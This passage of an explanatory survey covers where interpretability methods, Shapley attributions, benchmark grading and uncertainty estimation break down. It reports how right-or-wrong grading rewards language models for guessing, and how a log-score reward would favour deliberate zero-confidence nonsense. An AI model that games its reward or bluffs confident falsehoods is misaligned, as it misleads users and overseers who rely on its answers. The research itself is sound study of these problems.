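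Here the theorem explained a kind of failure that researchers already knew about. Bilodeau and colleagues open their paper by noting the many failures of attribution methods that others had found in experiments. Their own tests showed that the problem occurs in networks not designed to cause it.

A reliable alternative is to change the feature and measure how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to check whether changing ten pixels by 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. The check never labels an insensitive model as sensitive, and it detects a sensitive model over 90 percent of the time, as long as the output can't change too abruptly. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so the check would not work for a whole image.

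### Irrelevant features with high scores

Shapley values can also mislead when each feature has only two possible values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with these outputs:

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, so changing feature 2 would make no difference. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Learning it second lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The Shapley value averages these two effects, so feature 1 gets zero. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.25. A person who wanted to change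 the output and trusted these scores would change feature 2 instead of feature 1.

To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, examined all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by Shapley value on at least one input, but this happens in only 10 percent of individual predictions.

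Huang and Marques-Silva repeated the test on decision trees trained on six small datasets. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 31 percent of inputs overall, and on 3 to 59 percent depending on the dataset. These figures weight every possible input equally, including combinations of feature values that may never occur in practice. In the same experiments, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values on only 3.5 percent of inputs. SHAP users therefore face estimation errors as well as the problem with Shapley values themselves.

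Critics asked whether the problem was limited to such small classifiers. In reply, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) proved in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that it can also occur in models with numerical outputs, even when those outputs change smoothly. The proof shows that the problem is possible in many kinds of model, but not how often it occurs in the models people use.

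The problem in this example comes from the choice of v, not from the axioms. Suppose instead that v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Shapley's formula then gives feature 1 all the credit and feature 2 none, and it still satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on the same idea.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others that used Shapley values to judge the rules on who may join cancer trials. The study took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not directly cover this case, because it concerns features with many possible values and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. But the example with two features shows that a value of zero can result from two effects that cancel.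 This is a reason for caution, though Bilodeau and colleagues did not check whether the study had misjudged any of the rules. Huang and Marques-Silva predict that Shapley values will mislead decision makers, but they did not test this on any decision makers.

### Choosing training data

Data Shapley applies the same formula with training examples as the members of the group and v(S) as the accuracy of a model trained on the set S. Developers use the resulting values to decide which examples to keep.

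Suppose a developer can keep two of three examples. A and B are near-copies, so either one adds 10 points of accuracy, and both together also add 10. C always adds 4 points. A and B share the credit for their 10 points, so the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Keeping the two examples with the highest values means keeping A and B, for a gain of 10 points. Either of the other pairs would gain 14, so picking a pair at random would do better on average.

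Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved that selection by Data Shapley may be no better than random selection if v is unrestricted. They also found conditions under which it selects the best set. The simplest is that each example adds a fixed amount of accuracy regardless of which others are present, which rules out near-copies like A and B. These findings help explain why earlier experiments with Data Shapley had given mixed results.

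Splitting the credit between A and B makes sense if the developer wants to pay the people who supplied them, but using a fair division of past gains to predict what a new set would achieve is a mistake.

### What attributions are good for

Defenders of attribution methods can make a similar point about features. In the example with x² − x, −0.75 is the correct difference between the output and its baseline average. Completeness is useful to an insurer who has to divide a premium among a customer's characteristics, because the parts must add up to the total. The attribution is wrong only if someone reads it as a prediction of what changing the feature would do.

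*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, makes this argument in general form. It argues that no method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who publishes a ranking or heatmap should state the baseline and other choices behind it. Listing these choices would help experts avoid mistakes, but a rejected applicant who received the list would still not know whether to pay off a debt or look for a better-paid job.

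Attributions can also be useful without any guarantee if someone follows them up. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions. They inspected the network's design and found a flaw that made it treat those atoms alike, so the attributions only had to prompt the inspection.

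A newer theorem matters to people who use a model's ranking of features to learn about the world. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose two blood tests measure nearly the same thing. Training can produce one model that relies mainly on test A and another, equally accurate, that relies mainly on test B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. The paper includes a proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

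How much this matters depends on the user. An auditor who wants to know what one deployed model does can give up stability, because there is only one model to describe. A medical researcher who wants to know which test predicts a disease needs stability, because retraining the model might reverse the answer. Averaging the attributions over many models would give a more stable result, but it may leave A and B tied, which is probably correct in this case.

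### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internals to find the algorithm it uses. They often search for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to reproduce some behaviour, and then work out what each component does. Many different explanations may pass the usual tests for a circuit, whereas attribution axioms are meant to allow only one.

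In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. When they instead started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm matched perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of the network equally well.

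Networks trained on toy tasks might be unusual in this respect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested whether separate groups of neurons in real models could each do the same job. Such alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Spare circuits can make a behaviour harder to remove. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce it, an engineer who switches off one may see no change, even though the explanation correctly identified that group. Unlike the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, these findings don't prove the problem is unavoidable, and stricter tests could rule out some of the alternatives.

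## Does scoring that rewards guessing make language models overconfident?

A user who cannot check how a language model reached an answer could still rely on the model if it accurately reported how likely the answer was to be right. Developers can encourage or discourage accurate reporting by how they score answers. The usual grading of language models gives no credit for "I don't know", and some researchers blame it for much of the false information that models produce.

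### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports a probability q. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. An obvious penalty is the absolute error, |q − outcome|. The forecaster then expects to lose

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

The average penalty falls as the reported probability q rises, so the best report is 1. An honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for a false claim of certainty.

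The Brier score squares the error instead, so the penalty is (q − outcome)². If the forecaster's true belief is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p. The expected penalty is now 0.21 for reporting the true belief and 0.30 for falsely claiming certainty. The log score's penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, and its expected value is also smallest when q = p. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

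A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Absolute error is improper, but anyone using it can switch to a proper rule, so no impossibility theorem is involved.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models ask for an answer rather than a probability. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 on average, while abstaining scores 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. They call the proof trivial, since some answer always has a chance of being right.

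*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for scoring yes-or-no questions that allow "don't know": someone with no special information must expect at least as high a score from "don't know" as from either answer. Right-or-wrong grading fails this condition on every question.

A penalty for wrong answers corrects the problem. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering with confidence c earns c − (1 − c)L on average, which is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner should therefore set

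L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the 20 percent guess loses 2.2 points on average. Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reviewed ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards use. Nine, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than an honest refusal. HELM Capabilities uses WildBench and four of the other nine, and its organisers'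 switch from win rates to averages did nothing to discourage guessing.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same about four other well-known benchmarks. It adds that the incentive to guess is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. For open questions, guessing helps the score only if the model has some information about the answer.

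### Errors that begin before any grading

Language models learn to make things up during pretraining, before anyone grades their answers. At this stage, developers train a model to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on the errors of such models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthday never appears in the training text. A model that imitates its sources will state birthdays for such people about as often as the sources do. It has to invent the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for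 each person.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can abstain. If a share s of N training examples are facts that appear only once, then for birthdays, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s at 20 percent and δ at zero, the bound is about 8 percent for a million examples and 19 percent for a billion. If every fact appears many times, s is zero and the bound is uninformative. This fits experience, since models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong.

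This is a real impossibility theorem, because when many facts appear only once in the training text, no way of learning from it can make a model both calibrated and free of false statements. Calibration has an unusual meaning here. To measure δ for birthdays, an auditor would take all the replies to which the model gives a probability above 1/364 and compare how often they occur in the training text and in the model's output. A model that abstains on unfamiliar birthdays more often than its sources do is badly calibrated in this sense, but it can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, so that 75 percent of the answers it gives with 75 percent confidence are right. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a model from reporting its confidence accurately.

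Abstaining also avoids the errors themselves. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

The 2023 version of the theorem needs stronger assumptions than the birthday example suggests. According to *Innovation* (2026), the theorem assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Without a further assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, the bound also becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

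Other theorems on hallucination do not establish how often it happens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any list of models, there is a task on which every model makes at least one mistake. The proof defines the correct answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second to differ from the second model's, and so on. Like Arrow's theorem, this guarantees a failure somewhere. It also counts "I don't know" as a failure, although a model that abstains has not stated a falsehood.

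### Does grading keep models guessing?

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that many of these statements remain because benchmarks reward guessing. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) went further, arguing that training which penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error destroys calibration. The theorems prove neither claim. They show what a perfect test-taker would do and what a model that imitates text must do, but not why a particular chatbot guesses.

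Grading could affect models in two ways. If developers use right-or-wrong grades as the reward in training, each successful guess directly makes the model more likely to guess. Otherwise, grades affect models only by influencing people, who may reject a more cautious model because it scores lower. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that reforming a benchmark changes training itself only if developers also train on that benchmark.

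Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive that works through people. They gave four models from late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Their published scores imply these results, give or take a point:

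| Model | Right, wrong, no answer | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

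That shows that a bad incentive exists, but not that developers act on it. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered even without the safeguard, although its developer competes on the same leaderboards as the others. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which scores slightly lower on SimpleQA than the company's older o4-mini but makes far fewer errors because it abstains more.

The experiment also tested prompts that told the models abstaining would earn partial credit, which creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. With credit equivalent to a 1-point penalty, all four models scored higher than they did without an explanation of the scoring. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models guess partly because they haven't been told how much a mistake lowers their score.

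But with credit equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering. If they had only been adapting to exam rules, they would have stopped guessing once they had the new rules. They must also have misjudged how likely they were to be right. Right-or-wrong training might have caused that too, but this experiment can't show whether it did because it didn't vary the models' training.

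### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Some newer benchmarks penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranks models by an index on which a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention. As *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows, the benchmark's prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The prompt does not say how much better, so a model cannot work out how confident it should be before answering.

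The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) counted abstentions on 39 obscure factual questions. The models that made the most errors were hardly more likely to abstain than the more accurate ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro never abstained, but Gemini was wrong on only four questions, so abstaining could have prevented few errors. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a much smaller model, was wrong 70 percent of the time and abstained on fewer than 3 percent of the questions.

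*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also fail on questions that have no answer. The grading explanation predicts this if developers trained the models only on questions with known answers, because abstaining would then never earn a reward.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the direct effect of grades on training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another copy also had to state its confidence q, and received

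reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. They trained both on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
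|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it halved the error to 0.21 without reducing accuracy. That error is still large, so the improvement in calibration carried over only partly to new subjects.

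The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on 37 percent of HotpotQA questions and 46 percent of the others, and its calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.46. The figures match because it claimed almost complete confidence in nearly every answer. This is weaker evidence against right-or-wrong rewards than it appears, because the original model was already badly overconfident. If the original model overstated its confidence throughout, its figures imply an average confidence of about 93 percent on both sets of questions. The reward therefore made overconfidence a little worse, but most of it was there before.

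OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, suggest more clearly that later training causes overconfidence. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. That test used the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, whereas Damani and colleagues asked the model to write its confidence as a number. A model can assign accurate probabilities and still write "95 percent" because people in its training text often sound sure.

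Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the answers of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The second model's calibration errors were 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets, almost as low as those from the Brier term. So there was enough information to recognise many of the likely mistakes, but the right-or-wrong reward did not reward the first model for reporting it.

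In a similar experiment on mathematics, the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but became much less accurate on other subjects.

### Why the log score fails as a reward

Damani and colleagues proved that the Brier term, which rewards good calibration, doesn't encourage a model to give answers that are certainly wrong and report zero confidence in them. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

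If the log score replaces the Brier score, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For p = 0.5 this is −0.19, whereas deliberate nonsense with zero confidence earns 0. Nonsense earns more than the model's best answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. The log score is strictly proper, but propriety assumes that the forecaster can't choose what to forecast, and a language model that judges its own answers can.

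The Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used is closely related to the penalties for guessing. Suppose an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1, gives t points for "I don't know", and lets the model answer only when its stated confidence exceeds t. The model's average score is then 1/2 plus half the Brier reward. Training on the Brier reward therefore in effect trains a model for every threshold at once.

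This reward still doesn't train a model to abstain. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model reports its confidence accurately, which is more than the zero it would get for abstaining. The reward encourages the model to guess and to report how unsure it is. Someone else then has to decide how confident the model must be before users see its answer, and can set a higher threshold for medicine than for trivia.

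### Five proper rules, five forecasters

Every strictly proper rule rewards honesty. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, such as whether a particular candidate would win an election. The copies were trained on the same 7,076 questions and differed only in the scoring rule used as the reward. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the forecast probability of the event. Beta(2,8) penalizes mistakes at low probabilities most, while Beta(8,8) penalizes mistakes near 50 percent most. The table shows results on 965 new questions, with length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

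| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Average length of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

For comparison, always forecasting 28.5 percent, the share of events that happened, would give a Brier score of 0.204. All five rules improved the original model, but Beta(8,8) hardly improved its calibration and led to responses seven times as long as those from the spherical score.

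The small differences in the table are unreliable because each row comes from a single training run. In the table, the Brier-trained model had a slightly better Brier score than the log-trained one, as one might expect. When the team trained three copies with each rule, the order reversed. The Brier-trained copies averaged 0.1662 and the log-trained copies 0.1651, where lower is better. The log-trained copies were also better calibrated on average, though the worst of them did worse than the best Brier-trained copy. The contrast was clearer when the team used a statistical model to separate kinds of forecasting error. The Brier-trained copies made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained copies had less bias and less random variation.

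Propriety allows such differences because it determines only which report is best, not how much worse the others are. Suppose a model reports a 0.1 percent chance for an event whose true chance is 5 percent, and 55 percent for another whose true chance is 50 percent. Under the Brier score, each mistake adds about 0.0025 to the average penalty. Under the log score, the first adds 0.148 and the second 0.005, so the first penalty is about 29 times as large.

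With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and a perfect search for the best weights, training would remove both mistakes under either rule. Turtel and colleagues stopped after 200 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Which mistakes remain at that point depends on which ones the rule punished most, and also on chance, because training learns from the forecasts the model happens to produce. (A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, which is a separate problem.)

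### When only the winner gets a prize

A proper scoring rule can also fail to reward honest reporting if forecasters care about something other than their average score. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70 percent chance, and the best Brier score wins the only prize. If all ten report 70 percent, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of winning the draw. If one of them reports 100 percent instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time.

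Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real forecasting takes place in contests of this kind and that organisers seldom pay people according to a proper score. They report that forecasters in real contests do misstate their beliefs. One remedy is to draw the winner by lottery, with each person's chance of winning rising in proportion to their proper score. Honest reporting is then the best strategy again, although a weaker forecaster will sometimes win.

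A leaderboard of forecasting models has the same weakness if only first place brings attention. A developer could enter several versions that make bold forecasts and hope that one scores highest by luck, much as companies could test many private versions on Chatbot Arena. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score would not prevent this.

Reinforcement learning can also resemble a contest, because it often compares several attempts at the same question. Turtel and colleagues subtracted the group's average score from each forecast's score, which keeps honest forecasting the best strategy. They did not also divide by the spread of the group's scores, as is common, because the size of the reward would then depend on the model's other forecasts.

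### The grading argument and the five checks

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing whenever a model is unsure of an answer, including on ordinary inputs. The lower bound for pretrained models also applies to ordinary facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous.

The effect can be large. Three of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment gave wrong answers to between 28 and 47 percent of the questions while abstaining on 7 percent or fewer. SimpleQA deliberately uses difficult questions, however, so these rates are probably much higher than in everyday use.

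Confident falsehoods have certainly harmed people. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine in 2023 for submitting court cases that a chatbot had invented. It is less clear that the theory explains that episode. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references to books and articles don't fit their bound well, since most publications appear in many places. They suggest instead that neural networks are a poor way to store lists of publications. The fine also came before developers of reasoning models commonly used right-or-wrong rewards.

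Training with right-or-wrong rewards actively seeks out this weakness, and people who choose between models by accuracy add to the pressure.

Meteorologists and statisticians developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s, and examiners were penalising guesses long before language models existed, so benchmark designers could have foreseen the incentive to guess. But hallucination was already a well-known problem when Kalai and Vempala published their bound, so the theorem explained some of these errors after they had been observed. No one has tested whether leaderboards perpetuate the problem. To do so, researchers would need to check whether developers release more cautious models once the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers.

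## Can a model be trained to report how uncertain its own probabilities are?

Suppose one person gives a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and another says the same of an untossed coin. The probabilities are equal, but the second person has far more epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data. The difference matters to anyone who can get more data, because ten more tosses would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a lot. A doctor who reads "50 percent risk" would like to know whether half of such patients fall ill or whether the model has hardly seen any such patients.

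Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, is meant to express this difference by training a network to output a distribution over probabilities. For a coin, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which define a beta distribution over the possible chances of heads. The distribution's mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a + b grows. Someone who starts with no information and then sees h heads and t tails should arrive at a = 1 + h and b = 1 + t, so a + b works as a count of the evidence. With more than two outcomes, the network outputs one number for each, and the distribution is called a Dirichlet distribution. The method is attractive because it requires training only one network, whereas the usual alternative is to train many and see how much they disagree.

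### Why the outcomes cannot reward an honest answer

Training a network requires a loss, a penalty that compares the network's output with what happened. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) required that such a loss make the network's reported uncertainty fall as the data grow and vanish when the data are unlimited.

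Many evidential methods take an ordinary penalty for a single probability and average it over the reported distribution. If the true chance of heads is θ and the reported distribution has mean m and variance v, the expected Brier penalty is

θ(1 − θ) + (m − θ)² + v.

Variance adds to the penalty, so the best report has zero variance. The same problem arises with other penalties, because the averaged loss is linear in the distribution. An average of penalties can't be lower than the smallest of them, so the network does best by putting all its weight on the single best probability. It then reports complete certainty about that probability, whether it has seen ten tosses or one.

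Other methods apply the penalty to the mean of the distribution. This removes v from the formula, so the spread does not affect the score and the network can report any spread. The table shows both losses for a fair coin.

| Reported belief | Middle 95% of the distribution | Penalty averaged over the distribution | Penalty on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses seen | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.333 | 0.250 |
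| 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 47% to 53% | 0.2502 | 0.250 |
| Complete certainty of 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A cleverer loss might have escaped both problems. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore looked for any loss that is strictly proper for such distributions, so that a learner's true belief is always its only best report. There is none, and the reason is simple. If m is the mean of the learner's belief, then the learner expects any report R to cost

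m × loss(R, heads) + (1 − m) × loss(R, tails).

Only the mean of the belief, m, appears in this formula. The person who saw 1,000 tosses and the person who saw none both have m = 0.5, so they expect the same loss from every report. The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make each of them prefer their own honest answer.

The argument relies on scoring one outcome at a time. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives two heads in a row a chance of 1/4, while someone who thinks every bias equally likely gives it 1/3, since a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. A proper score for pairs of tosses could therefore distinguish between them. But developers rarely have such pairs, because most training sets contain one label for each photograph or patient.

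### A penalty for confidence

Developers noticed that networks became too certain, and most of them add a second penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, with a weight λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a large family of these methods then aims for. With the log score and a coin whose chance of heads is θ, the best report is a beta distribution with

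a = 1 + θ/λ and b = 1 + (1 − θ)/λ.

The best report doesn't depend on the number of tosses in the training data. With λ = 0.01 and a fair coin, it is what a person should believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, even if the network trained on ten million. The developer's choice of λ in effect sets how much evidence the report reflects.

For one coin, setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses gives exactly the right answer. Bengs and colleagues considered shrinking λ as the data grow, but objected that someone outside the model would then control its uncertainty. A single λ would also be hard to choose for a real network, which may have seen thousands of ordinary cats and three of a rare breed.

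The 2022 paper also tried to cover penalised losses, but Shen and colleagues found that two of its proofs treat the entropy of a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the theorem about small values of λ fails. The theorem about large values holds in a stronger form, because the reported uncertainty never vanishes for any λ above zero.

The simulation in the 2022 paper also seems to have tested a different loss from the one in the theorem. With a penalty weight of 1, the reported uncertainty about a fair coin fell from 9.6 after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, on a scale where 9.97 is complete ignorance, which is roughly how it should behave. But 100 tosses with a weight of 1 gave almost the same result as 1,000 tosses with a weight of 10 (8.189 and 8.190). This would make sense if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole data set, whereas the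 theorem counts it once for every toss.

### Did the reported uncertainty shrink?

Shen and colleagues trained several evidential methods on image datasets of different sizes and measured the average epistemic uncertainty on new images. Accuracy rose with more training data, but the reported uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The methods' estimates of randomness in the outcome were also unreliable, since they changed with λ even though the randomness in the data stayed the same.

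Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested evidential networks on an artificial task with known true probabilities, ranging from 50 to 90 percent. To find out how much uncertainty a network should report, they drew 100 fresh training sets, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. They did this for sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and compared the variation with the uncertainty that the evidential networks reported.

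The mismatch appeared at every size. Without a penalty, the averaged loss produced distributions close to a single point. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the variation among the 100 networks, especially for inputs outside the range of the training data. Trying five values of λ between 0.001 and 0.5 didn't remove the problem. As the formula suggests, the reported spread varied widely among 40 networks trained with the loss on the mean, using the same 1,000 examples but different random starting points.

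The variation among ordinary networks is a reasonable but imperfect standard, because 100 networks can agree and all be wrong. Jürgens and colleagues don't treat it as the true uncertainty. Still, a method whose answer changes with the random starting point is hard to defend under any standard.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Evidential methods have a good record at the related task of detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. They then mixed in four kinds of unfamiliar image, including house numbers and clothing. The table gives the chance that a random unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, averaged over the four kinds. Guessing would give 50 percent.

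| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 93% | 67% |
| Belief Matching | 94% | 71% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 20% | 49% |
| One network imitating 100 others | 93% | 76% |

The first two methods did very well on CIFAR-10, matching a network that had learned from the disagreements among 100 others, but they did worse than that network on CIFAR-100. The Natural Posterior Network usually reported more uncertainty about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. With another measure of uncertainty, it ranked the unfamiliar image as more uncertain about 63 percent of the time on CIFAR-10.

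Jürgens and colleagues point out that this task needs only relative uncertainty. A hospital that wants a person to check the strangest tenth of its scans only has to rank the scans correctly, which is possible even if every uncertainty estimate is wrong. The hospital would need accurate estimates to judge whether it has collected enough data.

Shen and colleagues also explain where the order comes from. Training pushes the total evidence up to about 1/λ on familiar images, and nothing pushes it as high on unfamiliar ones. Some methods also train it to be low on a sample of unfamiliar images. An existing kind of detector, which uses a quantity called energy, works in nearly the same way but is not presented as a measure of evidence. Experiments by Shen and colleagues support this explanation. When they replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error that had a similar target, the networks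 detected unfamiliar images about as well. Detection also improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raises the target from 10 imaginary observations to 10,000. So the best setting for detection can also produce the highest reported evidence, regardless of what data the network has seen.

### Learning from disagreement

The theorem rules out learning epistemic uncertainty from single outcomes, but a network can learn it from the probabilities that other networks predict. Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random 80 percent of the data, and then trained one more network to reproduce the spread of their predicted probabilities. The uncertainty that this last network reported fell steadily as the data grew.

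The method gives up much of the reduction in computation that made evidential deep learning attractive, because it requires training the 100 networks first. The size of the uncertainty it reports is also doubtful, because random subsets of 80 percent of the data overlap a great deal. For a coin's probability of heads, estimates from such subsets would vary only half as much as estimates from entirely new data. The reported uncertainty would then shrink at the right rate as the data grows, but it would always be too small.

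### Forecasts that are ranges

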